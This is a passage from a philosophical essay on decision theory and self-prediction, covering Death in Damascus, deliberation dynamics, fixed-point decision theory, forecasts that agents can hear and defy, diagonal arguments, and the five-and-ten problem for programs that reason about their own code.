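An evidential reasoner can also deliberate in steps. Ellery Eells argued that in cases like this one, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction. Once the man fully knows his beliefs and desires, his choice gives him no further evidence about the book. Simon Huttegger added this idea to Skyrms's model as a second rule. The man starts with a credence of 0.9 that the book lists Aleppo if he goes there, and 0.1 that it lists Aleppo if he stays. As he deliberates, the two credences move towards each other until his choice is no longer evidence about the book.

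Khan shows that the way the figures converge matters here, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential reasoner ends up agreeing with the causal one whatever path the figures take. If the figures meet halfway, at 0.5, then staying is better than going at every moment along the way by exactly 1, the utility lost by making the journey. The man's credence in going drops to 0, whereas the causal reasoner's stops at 0.4375. If the figures instead meet below 0.45, going ends up better. The evidential reasoner would stop where the causal one does only if the two rules ran at exactly the right relative speeds.

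The halfway version also leaves the man with a strange set of beliefs. He is certain that he will stay and knows that Death is right 90% of the time, yet he thinks the book is as likely to name Aleppo as Damascus. That could be reasonable only if he had learned, by deliberating, everything that Death's prediction relied on. Huttegger allows that a predictor may know things about an agent that the agent can't find out by deliberating, and Death seems likely to be such a predictor.

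### What the resting point means

The causal reasoner's credence has settled at 0.4375, but he still has to choose where to be tomorrow. Decision theorists disagree about what that credence means for him.

Frank Arntzenius takes the resting point to describe something the man can do. In *No Regrets* (2007), he argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. The man can foresee regretting either city, because once he has chosen it he will think the book probably names it. Armendt explains that Arntzenius therefore has him perform a mixed act, which means acting while he has the credences of the resting point. This act leads to Aleppo with probability 0.4375 and to Damascus with probability 0.5625. Arntzenius also thinks that an ideally rational person would be at the resting point all along, and that the step-by-step model only shows that there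 is one.

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such problems this proposal depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility. The man's figures suggest one way this could happen. The calculation that gives 0.4375 assumes Death has a 90% chance of being right about where he goes, but this is no longer true if he lets a random device choose and Death can't foresee the result. If Death can foresee the result, randomising gains the man nothing. Skyrms adds that using a device may not be worthwhile, and that a demon might detect that the agent is randomising even if it can't predict the outcome.

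In Skyrms's own model, the agent can perform only the pure acts of going and staying. If his credence settles between 0 and 1, Khan explains, he is in a state of indecision. That seems a natural description of a man who has thought the matter through and still can't say where he will be, but it doesn't give him a way to reach a decision.

James Joyce thinks the man has no further problem to escape. Both acts are worth 4.5, so they are tied and he may pick either. He may regret his choice afterwards, but Joyce doesn't think this makes it irrational. Joyce does insist that the man reach the resting point before he picks, because his own leanings are free information about the book and he shouldn't decide while free information is still coming in.

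Armendt thinks even this asks too much. At every moment, causal decision theory recommends whatever is best by the agent's credences at that moment. If the man has to answer when p is 0.7, he should stay. Further deliberation may take time and effort, and someone who can see that it would end in a tie can skip it and "just pick". Armendt uses the same point to answer Andy Egan's proposed counterexample to causal decision theory, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Suppose she doesn't expect to shoot, and so is 80% confident that she would hit. Shooting is then worth 6. But as she becomes inclined to shoot, she starts to suspect that she has the lesion, and if her confidence drops to 30%, shooting is worth −4. Egan thinks that shooting is plainly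 irrational and that causal decision theory recommends it. Armendt replies that the theory recommends it only for the credences she had at the start, and that Egan holds the theory to that advice after her credences have changed. Schwarz agrees that nobody defends a causal theory that would tie an agent to the credences she had before deliberating.

Treating the resting point as a tie fits the model best, since the man's two acts have equal expected utility there. But this works only if he doesn't know how he breaks ties. If he knows that he always stays at home when he can't decide, his credence in going drops to 0, and the tie disappears. Skyrms makes this point about the mean demon, where an agent who also knows how she will break ties has no credences she can consistently hold.

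A more basic complaint is that the value of 4.5 doesn't reflect the man's knowledge that he has only a 10% chance of surviving, wherever he goes. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory, uses a version of the story in which Death is always right and the journey costs $1,000. It says the man should obviously stay and save the money. A causal reasoner who expects to stay will want to leave for Aleppo, as if Death could foresee everything about him except his final decision. A defender of causal decision theory can reply that the 4.5 is meant for comparing the man's acts given that the book is already written, which it is, and not for forecasting how well he will do. This is a fair reply, but it means that the agent's value for an act differs from how well he expects to do, and a model of his uncertainty has to keep track of both.

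### Beliefs that help to produce the decision

In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce replies to Levi's case against act credences. He argues that causal decision theory doesn't force agents to predict their own acts, so Levi's criticism doesn't apply to it. But he also argues that an agent who makes a deliberate decision must have beliefs about that decision, because those beliefs are part of what causes her to act, though they don't justify the act.

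In Liu and Price's account of his reasoning, Joyce distinguishes an act from the decision to do it. If Ada sees accepting as under her control, she is certain that she will accept if she decides to and that she won't if she decides not to. So all her evidence about what she will do on Friday comes through evidence about what she will decide. As accepting comes to look better, she grows more confident that she will decide to accept, and when she is certain of this, she has decided.

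This seems to allow her to believe whatever she likes. She could go from 0.7 to 1 without learning anything about the job, and people shouldn't usually become certain of something without new evidence. Joyce answers with the philosopher David Velleman's idea that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling. Ada's growing confidence that she will accept makes it more likely that she will, so the belief is evidence for itself. In later work, Joyce concluded that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free doesn't have to match her beliefs about her present act to the evidence she had beforehand. This doesn't apply to acts that depend on later deliberation, such as whether she will put up with the commute next winter.

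Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. When Levi says that Ada can't predict her choice while she is making it, he means that she can't have a credence about it based on evidence in the ordinary way. Joyce accepts this, because his self-fulfilling beliefs aren't based on earlier evidence. Ramsey and Levi would say that what Joyce calls a belief about her decision is a partly formed intention. Joyce describes a state that both fits the world, as a belief is supposed to, and makes the world fit it, as an intention is supposed to.

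They also challenge Joyce on when an agent becomes free to set aside her earlier evidence. Suppose a coin has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it is face up, but that gives nobody a reason to ignore the evidence about the coin before the toss. If Ada's decision were like the toss, she would have to respect her earlier evidence until she decided. On Liu and Price's transparency argument, she sets that evidence aside as soon as she starts to deliberate. They therefore consider Joyce's "need not" too weak.

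Their diagnosis fits Ada better than it fits the man in Damascus. He uses his 0.7 to calculate a 0.66 probability that Aleppo is in the book, just as he would use a credence of 0.7 about someone else's choice. He couldn't do this if 0.7 only measured how strongly he leaned towards going, because the strength of a leaning isn't a probability. He could still treat his leaning as evidence about the book, since Death may have foreseen it, but he would need a separate estimate of how often people who lean that strongly have Aleppo in the book, and the problem doesn't give one. So the model needs act credences that are really credences, even if their source is unusual. They then also have a use in deliberation, which Spohn denied. The man's act credence matters only as evidence about the book, and he could ignore it if he could read the book, so he still isn't reasoning from "I'll probably go"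 to "I should go".

### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce gives self-fulfilling beliefs a part in deliberation, while *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) describes a decision theory in which an agent decides only by choosing among such beliefs. Scott Garrabrant suggested the name, which is short for "fixed-point decision theory". Demski's first example is magic that works only for people who believe it will. Someone who wants this magic to work should believe in it, and that belief would be correct.

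An agent in *FixDT* begins with a function f for each event, rather than the single probability an ordinary agent begins with. f(x) is the probability the event would have if she believed it to degree x. If she thinks her beliefs make no difference to the event, f is constant. Her credence must be a fixed point, meaning that f(x) = x, so that believing it doesn't make it wrong. Among the fixed points, she must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

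Some functions have no fixed point. For example, the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half" is true if the agent's probability for it is below one half and false otherwise, so she can't settle on any value. Demski avoids this by requiring f to be continuous, which rules out sudden jumps. The function can still fall steeply from 1 to 0 near one half, but it must cross the line f(x) = x as it falls. The man in Damascus has the same problem. If he always goes when going looks better, f is 1 below 0.4375 and 0 above it. Smoothing the jump gives him a fixed point close to 0.4375.

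Ada's decision illustrates how an agent can choose between fixed points. Suppose that what she says on the phone on Friday depends on what she expects to say, and that if her credence in accepting is x, she will accept with probability 2x − x². At x = 0.7 this probability is 0.91, so a credence of 0.7 would be too low. The only fixed points are 0, where she is certain that she will decline and does, with an expected utility of 0.5, and 1, where she is certain that she will accept and does, with an expected utility of 0.6. She should therefore settle on 1, after which she will accept without having to decide anything further.

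A model doesn't need a list of the agent's options if the agent's probabilities can affect what happens. For example, a robot's motor might switch on when the robot's probability that the motor will switch on is high enough. The motor is then just a part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities, and the model doesn't have to label it as an output. Herrmann wanted to recover an agent's options from her probabilities and desirabilities. In *FixDT*, an agent controls whatever her beliefs would make true.

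### Which fixed points an agent can learn

The robot still needs to find out what its beliefs control, unless someone has programmed this in. *FixDT* casts doubt on whether it can do so, because an agent sees only what happens given what she believed, never what would have happened if she had believed something else.

If Ada's function is x² instead, the fixed points are still 0 and 1, but 1 is now unstable. If she is 90% confident that she will accept, she accepts with probability 0.81. If she lowers her credence to match, the probability drops to 0.66, and repeating this adjustment moves it towards 0. Demski calls a fixed point like 0 here attractive and one like 1 repulsive. With the earlier function, 2x − x², a credence of 0.9 led to acceptance with probability 0.99, so 1 was attractive and 0 repulsive.

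Suppose Ada isn't sure which function is correct, and gives equal weight to two hypotheses, the true x² and the false x/2. Their average is x²/2 + x/4, whose only fixed point between 0 and 1 is 0, so she settles on 0 and declines. Both hypotheses predicted that she would decline at a credence of 0, so she gets no evidence against the false one and never discovers that she would have accepted if she had been certain of accepting.

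If the true function is 2x − x² instead, the average with x/2 has a second fixed point at 0.5, and she prefers it to 0. At a credence of 0.5, the true hypothesis gives accepting a probability of 0.75 and the false one gives it 0.25. Over a run of similar decisions, she would accept about three quarters of the time, so the true hypothesis would gain weight. When it has three quarters of the weight, the second fixed point is at about 0.83, and that point approaches 1 as the false hypothesis loses its remaining weight. This is why Demski suggests that an agent may be able to learn attractive fixed points even though she can't learn repulsive ones. However, if the false hypothesis starts with two thirds of the weight or more, 0 is again the only fixed point and she stays there.

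An attractive fixed point may also be the wrong one to learn. In Demski's example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network predicted, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the banks do worse and worse. The network could report figures 10% too low, but its viewers might notice and correct for it, and the figures would no longer be honest probabilities. Another remedy is to build motors that shift the agent's probabilities towards good outcomes before responding to them. Demski objects that such a motor would have to compute which outcomes are good, so it might as well choose the best act directly, as in ordinary decision theory.

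In a comment on *FixDT*, Vanessa Kosoy sees nothing wrong with allowing only attractive fixed points and sketches how an agent could learn over time with that restriction. The agent watches two two-position switches. She controls one through her beliefs, and the other behaves like a fair coin, but she doesn't know which is which. For the switch she controls, a credence of x in a position produces that position with probability ½ + ½∛(2x − 1). This probability is further from one half than her credence is (0.6 gives 0.79, and 0.9 gives 0.96), so 0 and 1 are attractive fixed points and one half is a repulsive one.

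At first she gives each switch an even chance of being the one she controls. She can then settle on a credence of about 0.68 for the position she wants, halfway between the 0.85 chance of getting it if she controls the switch and the 0.5 chance if the switch is random. If the first switch keeps landing as she wants and the second looks random, the evidence favours her controlling the first. Her fixed point then moves close to 1 for the first switch and to one half for the second. She has learned what she controls without being given a list of acts. Kosoy adds that the method fails if the response weakens her credences instead of exaggerating them. If the response is ½ + ½(2x − 1)³, for example, a credence of 0.9 produces the position only 76% of the time. Her average of the two hypotheses then has only one fixed point, so she has nothing to choose between. The sketch covers only one very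 simple environment, but the attractive points do what Demski hoped they would there.

### Whether an observer could hold the same number

A fixed point is a credence that further deliberation would not change, so it seems natural to expect the agent's credence about her own choice to match an observer's there. An observer who knew the man's payoffs and Death's record could calculate 0.4375 just as he can.

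The observer wants a figure that matches what people in the man's position do, and this may differ from the man's own 0.4375. If nine out of ten of them stay at home once they find the two cities equally good, the observer should say 0.1. The man can't adopt that figure, because at 0.1 going to Aleppo is worth 7.2 and staying only 1.8. His 0.4375 comes from the payoffs and the reliability of the forecast, and contains no information about how he breaks ties. If he performs Arntzenius's mixed act, 0.4375 is the chance that he goes, for both him and the observer. If he is undecided or simply picks, their figures may agree only by accident.

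In *FixDT*, if Ada settles on a credence of 1 that she will accept, and her friend knows this, the friend should also be certain that she will accept. The two credences agree, and are both correct, because Ada will do what she is sure of doing. But Ada chose hers from the fixed points because of what it would bring about, whereas her friend had to find out which one she chose.

Until the friend knows which credence Ada will settle on, the two can't even share the same credence that she will accept. Suppose that with the function 2x − x² the friend is 70% confident that Ada will settle on 1 and 30% confident that she will settle on 0. The friend's credence that she will accept is then 0.7, which may be a very good forecast. But Ada can't settle on 0.7, because if she did, she would accept with probability 0.91.

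## A forecast the agent can hear and defy

If Ada's friend tells her the forecast, Ada can take it into account when she decides, and she may even decide to prove it wrong.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, analyses a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds in a forecast of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build, since an ordinary program can turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0.

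The box seems to cause trouble for determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at one time fix its state at every later time. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws and the position and momentum of every particle, and so could calculate the whole future. Suppose this predictor is part of the universe and has to enter its forecast into the box. It should be able to work out which light will flash, but the box flashes red if it enters "green" and green if it enters "red".

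Ismael doesn't think the puzzle can be solved by supposing that something would always go wrong, such as the box jamming or the predictor making a mistake. Philosophers often treat time travel this way. A man who goes back to kill his grandfather before his father's conception must fail somehow, perhaps by slipping on a banana peel. But ordinary deterministic laws don't restrict how the world can start out, so they can't guarantee an accident every time one is needed. The mistake must lie in inferring from determinism that such a predictor is possible.

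### Why the predictor fails

Part of Ismael's answer is that a predictor inside the universe can't establish that its list of past events is complete, however many it adds. The events on the list fix the future only if they are all the past events there are. Newton's laws allow a universe that contains all of them and also another body whose pull changes what happens next. The limit is sharper in relativity, where no influence travels faster than light. A flash one second from now could depend on what is happening up to 300,000 kilometres away, and information about that can't have reached the predictor yet.

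The forecast is also one of the causes of the flash, so to calculate which light will flash, the predictor needs the forecast it is still trying to work out.

This second point seems to explain more about the box. Distant bodies hardly affect a well-made box, and an engineer with the wiring diagram can say which light will flash for either input. A predictor with the same diagram still can't enter a correct forecast, because entering "green" makes the box flash red and entering "red" makes it flash green. Suppose the predictor enters "green". An onlooker who knows this and says nothing to the box can predict that it will flash red. The predictor can work that out too, but it can't tell the box. Determinism therefore fixes which light flashes without guaranteeing that anyone can correctly announce it to the box.

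Takács argues that an omniscient predictor cannot exist and that scientific determinism contradicts itself. The silent onlooker counts against this, at least for the box, because their forecast is correct and causes no contradiction. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues instead that the puzzle has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That seems right for a forecaster who stays silent, but one who has to tell the system the forecast does face a limit.

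The limit is narrow. Ismael's *The Open Universe* describes a computer that displays answers to factual questions. Someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be false, because displaying "no" makes the true answer "yes", and vice versa. Any other computer could answer the question truthfully, and so could this one at any other time.

### A program that runs its own forecaster

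The box needs someone else to supply the forecast. In a version of the puzzle that Michael Scriven published in 1965, the device computes the forecast itself and then does the opposite. The same idea gives a proof that applies to every forecaster a computer could run. Logicians call this kind of proof a diagonal argument.

Let P be a program that forecasts what other programs will decide. Given a program's code and a description of a yes-or-no problem, P always stops and prints "yes" or "no". Suppose P is right about every program that reaches an answer.

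1. Write a program D that begins by obtaining a copy of its own code. The recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s, guarantees that this is possible. For any computable procedure that operates on a program's code, there is a program that carries out the procedure on its own code.
2. D gives P this code and the problem it is facing, and waits for P's forecast.
3. If P forecasts "yes", D answers "no". If P forecasts "no", D answers "yes".
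4. P always stops, so D always reaches an answer, and that answer is always the opposite of P's forecast. P is therefore wrong about D on every problem, which contradicts the supposition.

The theorem shows that the first step is possible, even though a program that contained a full copy of itself would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on. The program avoids this regress by containing a text that it uses twice, once as instructions to follow and once as material to copy. Programs that prove things about their own code rely on a similar trick.

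The argument assumes that P is computable and always gives an answer. If P ran forever on D, D would never answer either, and P would have made no mistake. The argument also assumes that D has access to P and enough time to finish running it. If D had to answer before P finished, D would have no forecast to reverse.

D is designed to defeat P in particular. A second forecaster that runs P and reverses its forecast is right about D every time. So the argument shows that every forecaster is wrong about some agent, but it doesn't produce a single agent that defeats them all.

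### Whether anything is quicker than deciding

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) uses similar reasoning to explain why people don't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. Lloyd assumes that decisions are physical processes and that a computer, possibly a quantum one, could in principle simulate them. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no decisions.

He starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. A person's deliberation might also go on forever, so no method can tell, for every decider, whether they will reach a decision, let alone which one. Better methods can fail less often, but every method must fail sometimes.

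Real decisions have deadlines, as Ada's does, so Lloyd adds one. The decider gets a number of computing steps that depends on the lengths of its own description and the problem's, and failing to answer by the deadline counts as "no". A forecast is now always possible, because the forecaster can run the decider until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether a method that works for all deciders could always finish within the decider's own time limit.

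He imagines a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem, where each entry is the decider's answer by the deadline. Deciders and problems are numbered, so the table has a diagonal where decider 1 faces problem 1, decider 2 faces problem 2, and so on. Suppose a method could fill in any entry within the deadline. A decider G could then use it to find the diagonal entry for whatever problem it faced and give the opposite answer. Ignoring the few extra steps this takes, G would also meet the deadline, so it would have its own row. But where that row crosses the diagonal, G's answer would have to be the opposite of itself, so no such method exists. The argument adapts a 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who also showed that the diagonal with its answers reversed can be computed in time that grows no faster than the square of the deadline.

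Lloyd's proof shows only that any method that can predict every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. He concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself, and he also makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the person making it. The proof doesn't support the stronger claim, and one of his own stories is a counterexample. For years he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. In the same way, Ada's friend might need a minute to predict a choice that takes Ada a week.

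Lloyd also argues that a universal decider, which can run any program, can't answer every question about its own future behaviour. It can run a program like D that reverses whatever the decider's forecaster predicts, making the forecast wrong. The argument depends on universality, because a machine that always declines could easily contain a correct forecast of itself.

Ismael thinks that computing has little to do with an agent's ability to defy a forecast. Even if Ada could simulate her own decision instantly and solve the halting problem, she could still look at the result and do the opposite, so that ability doesn't come from slow computing. But Lloyd's result may help to explain why a person doesn't know what she will choose even when she has heard no forecast and has no wish to defy one.

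These results support different claims. The diagonal argument shows that no computable forecaster is right about every agent, even if nobody announces a forecast. Lloyd's argument shows that an agent who can run any program cannot always foresee her own choices, though she may foresee most of them. Any announced forecast can be defied if its hearer can understand it, has time to react, and is inclined to do the opposite, and this claim depends on neither proof. The box with two lights meets these conditions, although it makes no forecasts of its own.

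### Whether Ada has to believe it

A person can choose to behave like the box. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks readers to imagine making it their policy to defy any forecast they hear, and expects most to think nothing would stop them. The neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought this ability affects what a person should believe about herself, even if her brain is a deterministic machine.

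MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, imagines a super-scientist who can see everything in your brain and shows you a written description of what it will do. Reading a description of your breathing may excite you and change how fast you breathe, but the scientist can allow for that and find a description that will be correct once you have read it. MacKay thinks this is impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because believing the description would change that part and make the description out of date. The scientist's forecast may be valid as long as he keeps it to himself, but "you would be wrong to believe" it.

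MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* applies this to a choice between porridge and prunes. If someone tells you that you are about to choose porridge, you have a fresh chance to make up your mind. A super-observer who tried to allow for the effect of telling you would also have to allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end. MacKay grants that an observer who kept quiet could be right. He doesn't think this makes you less responsible, since you have the power to prove the forecast wrong and the observer's silence only denies you the opportunity.

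In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay argues that a forecast of your own choice doesn't require your unconditional assent, even if onlookers are right to accept it. A claim requires your unconditional assent if accepting the theory and data behind it commits you to the claim, whether you like it or not. Astronomers' dates for future eclipses meet this condition.

This is convincing if Ada is contrary, but she may be happy to do what her friend predicts. With two options and a forecast that names one of them, she could respond in four ways:

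| Ada's attitude | Told "you'll accept" | Told "you'll decline" | Forecasts that come true if she hears them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set on accepting | Accepts | Accepts | "You'll accept" |
| Set on declining | Declines | Declines | "You'll decline" |
| Obliging | Accepts | Declines | Both |
| Contrary | Declines | Accepts | Neither |

The row that describes her may depend on how much she would enjoy proving her friend wrong. Accepting is worth 0.6 to her and declining 0.5. If surprising her friend adds 0.05 and the friend tells her she will accept, declining is worth 0.55, so she still accepts. If the surprise adds 0.2 instead, declining is worth 0.7, so she declines. With the same 0.2, if the friend tells her she will decline, accepting is worth 0.8, so she accepts. A contrary agent can therefore be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility.

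MacKay's argument as it stands fits only the last row, the only one in which Ada would be wrong to believe either forecast. If she is obliging, she would be right to believe whichever forecast she heard. The evidence therefore doesn't commit her to one of them, so MacKay's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. She is in much the same position as someone choosing among beliefs that would each be true if held.

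If Ada is set on accepting, MacKay's conclusion seems to fail. The evidence shows that she will accept no matter what anyone tells her, and anyone who believes that evidence is committed to the forecast, as with an eclipse. Reading the forecast must still change something in her brain, as MacKay could reply, but a forecast that she will accept doesn't describe her brain in such detail. It can remain correct despite many small changes, as the forecast of her breathing did. Hieronymi's happy cases are like this. The forecast can then have a claim on Ada's belief about whether she will accept, but it still doesn't settle for her whether to accept.

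A forecaster can still be right even if each announcement changes the probability and calls for another correction. Suppose Ada rather dislikes being predictable, and accepts with probability 1 − x/2 when her friend tells her the probability is x. If the friend announces 0.7, she accepts with probability 0.65. If the friend announces 0.65 instead, the probability is 0.675, and if the friend announces 0.675, it is about 0.66. The corrections get smaller and converge on a fixed point of two thirds, so the friend can announce two thirds and be right.

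These cases are also a problem for MacKay's distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts. He calls an act involuntary if the person could be told of it beforehand and would have no power to help or hinder it, as with a sneeze that has gone too far to stop. He calls a physically determined act voluntary if no forecast of it could stay valid once the person had heard it. But when Ada is set on accepting, the forecast stays valid and she still accepts voluntarily. No forecast stays valid for the box with two lights, yet nobody would say it flashes voluntarily. His remark about power is more promising, because Ada could decline if she chose, even though she won't.

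### When the forecaster knows everything

The philosopher Amanda Askell argues in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that if an agent is free to choose, her act can't always be predicted, even with complete information about her and her circumstances, and even if she leaves nothing to chance. This claim is weaker than the view that deliberation crowds out prediction, because it allows many accurate forecasts, including forecasts of one's own acts. It is also broader, because it applies to other people's forecasts as well as the agent's own.

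In Askell's example, a machine predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy. Bob is a rebel who doesn't do an act if he sees a forecast giving it a probability of 50% or more, and does it if the probability is lower. When he hasn't seen the forecast, the machine is as accurate about him as about anyone else. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

Three assumptions can't all be true here: that some process always predicts accurately, that some process always does something different from any forecast it is given of its own behaviour, and that someone connects the two. In the halting problem, people reject the first assumption, and in the story of the grandfather they usually reject the second. Askell thinks it implausible that Bob can't rebel against a forecast that someone else shows him, and unsatisfying to suppose that the machine would break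 down whenever the researchers tried to show him one, so the remaining option is to reject the assumption of a perfect predictor.

Askell sees more room for doubt when Bob predicts himself. In the moment between intending to act and acting, he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction, which he then can't defy. Joyce is right that "I'm likely to do this, so I should" is a fallacy, but defying a prediction needn't involve bad reasoning. If Bob enjoys being contrary, what he or others expect him to do affects what he will enjoy, so he can reasonably take it into account.

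Stating the forecast as a probability doesn't help against Bob, because his behaviour jumps at 50%, so no probability stays correct once he hears it. If he responded gradually, doing the act with probability 1 − x when told x, a forecast of 50% would be correct but of little use to anyone who wanted to know what he would do.

Askell's argument is sound if predicting Bob means showing him a correct forecast. It doesn't show that full information is insufficient to predict him in the ordinary sense. A second machine, whose output Bob never sees, could work out what the first will show him and predict that he will do the opposite. The argument also doesn't depend on Bob being free or deliberating, since it applies equally to the box with two lights. Askell accepts that the difficult cases are those where a forecast affects what it predicts, and doubts that the limit should worry us much.

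An observer can therefore keep an accurate and very detailed model of Ada. With enough information, her friend could know what she will do if she hears nothing and how she would respond to each thing the friend might say. But it may be hard to keep the model accurate when people know each other. If the friend books a room for a farewell party and Ada hears about it, she has learned the forecast without anyone telling her. MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, argues that when two people are in real dialogue, each forms a picture of the other's thinking, so no complete description of their joint future can be true regardless of what they think of it. Giving Ada the whole list of how she would respond to each forecast may not avoid the problem, because the list is itself something new for her to respond to. If she is contrary enough, no version of it will be correct once she has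 read it.

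## A program that reasons about its own code

Ada's friend can keep a forecast accurate by not telling her about it, but this doesn't work for a program that reads its own code, because the program may work out the forecast itself. Knowing what it will do can then spoil its reasoning about what it should do, even if it isn't built to defy forecasts.

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to illustrate the trouble. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and only money counts. They chose this example because, even for such an easy decision, it is hard to say how an agent that knows its own behaviour should work out what would happen if it behaved differently. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will get such a choice wrong in practice.

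### A proof that ten dollars is worth nothing

Let A be the program's output, 5 or 10, and let U be its payoff, which equals A. The program has the code for both. It reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". It outputs 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and 10 otherwise.

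If the program searches for long enough, it always takes 5, even though the design looks safe. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that a formal system that can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" can also prove P. A system can therefore prove a sentence of this form only for statements it can already prove.

Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

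1. Suppose the system proves P.
2. The program finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes 5.
3. Its payoff is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program doesn't take 10. In logic, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is false only if the program takes 10 and gets something other than 0, so the second half of P is also true.
5. So if the system proves P, then P is true. The system can work this out from the code.
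6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The program finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, though it sounds circular. The program takes 5 because it has proved that if it takes 10, it gets nothing, and that statement is true because the program takes 5. The system can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10", but neither this nor thinking for longer helps. In *FixDT*, an agent could choose among self-fulfilling beliefs, whereas this program acts on a bad one because it finds a proof of it.

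The problem can arise even without the seemingly rigged instructions that make 10 the default and 5 the response to a proof. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that looks for any proof of what each act yields, trying short proofs first. It takes 10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if someone replaces U with a complicated program that provably does the same thing, the genuine proofs become long. A spurious proof can stay short because it bypasses the details of U, so the program may find it first.

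In *UDT with Known Search Order*, a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT), Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out that a spurious proof of this kind requires the program to know the order in which it would find proofs. Otherwise it can't infer "I will act on that proof" from "there is a proof that taking 10 yields 0", since it might find the non-spurious proof first.

### An act that will not happen

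In ordinary speech, "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" describes what taking the ten leads to, but in the program's logic it does not. Once an act is certain not to happen, every statement that begins "if the program does it" is true, however it ends. Slepnev (2011) remarks in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that it is then true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Bonanno's model of the hotel guest uses the same kind of "if" safely, because the guest must consider at least one world possible for each tap he could turn.

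An observer who is certain what a program will do has the same difficulty. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure for finding the best option open to a given program. It tries payoffs from highest to lowest and picks the first option for which it can prove "if the program chooses this, it gets that payoff". Suppose High pays 3, Medium pays 2 and Low pays 1, and the program only outputs "Low". The procedure can prove that the program won't choose Medium, so it can also prove "if the program chooses Medium, it gets 3". If it considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would also count as an agent.

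Probabilities have a similar problem. Ada's act credence cancelled out of Jeffrey's formula whether it was 0.7 or 0.1, but it can't cancel at 0, because the desirability of accepting is then 0/0. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own hardware keeps the desirability defined, but it can then reflect what would cause the act instead of what the act would bring about. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes that act, the agent expects that radiation has damaged it, so it may wrongly rate the act as bad.

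People can somehow handle such questions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking someone who is sure to take the ten what would happen if they took the five. The person may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", but still sees that taking the five would be bad. A formal agent may have equally absurd expectations about the act it won't take, but in its case that act is the better one.

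The answer also looks obvious from outside, because an observer can replace the program with another and see what the replacement earns. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this observer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, leaving a place where different agents can be inserted. The program can't find that division by examining the world, which contains only the program that is actually there.

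### Doing whatever it proves it won't do

Slepnev describes a fix worked out with Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing its options, the program checks whether the formal system proves that the program won't take a particular action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the one with the highest payoff. Slepnev calls the added check "playing chicken with the universe."

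If the system proved that the program won't take 10, the program would take 10, and the system would have proved something false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove this. It also can't prove "if A = 10 then U = 0", because together with "if A = 10 then U = 10" that would show that the program doesn't take 10. The system can prove only the correct payoffs, so the program takes 10.

Anyone who trusts the formal system can follow this argument and be certain that the program will take 10. The program is as predictable as before, but its own formal system can't prove what it will do. The rule works like the program in the diagonal argument that reversed its forecaster's answer, except that here the system can't make the forecast because the program would reverse it.

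The repair has several drawbacks. Slepnev's version needs an oracle that determines whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer can do in general. Benson-Tilsen objects that the program seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. A program that takes any action to which it assigns probability 0 may end up assigning that action an infinitesimal probability, which is hardly better than 0.

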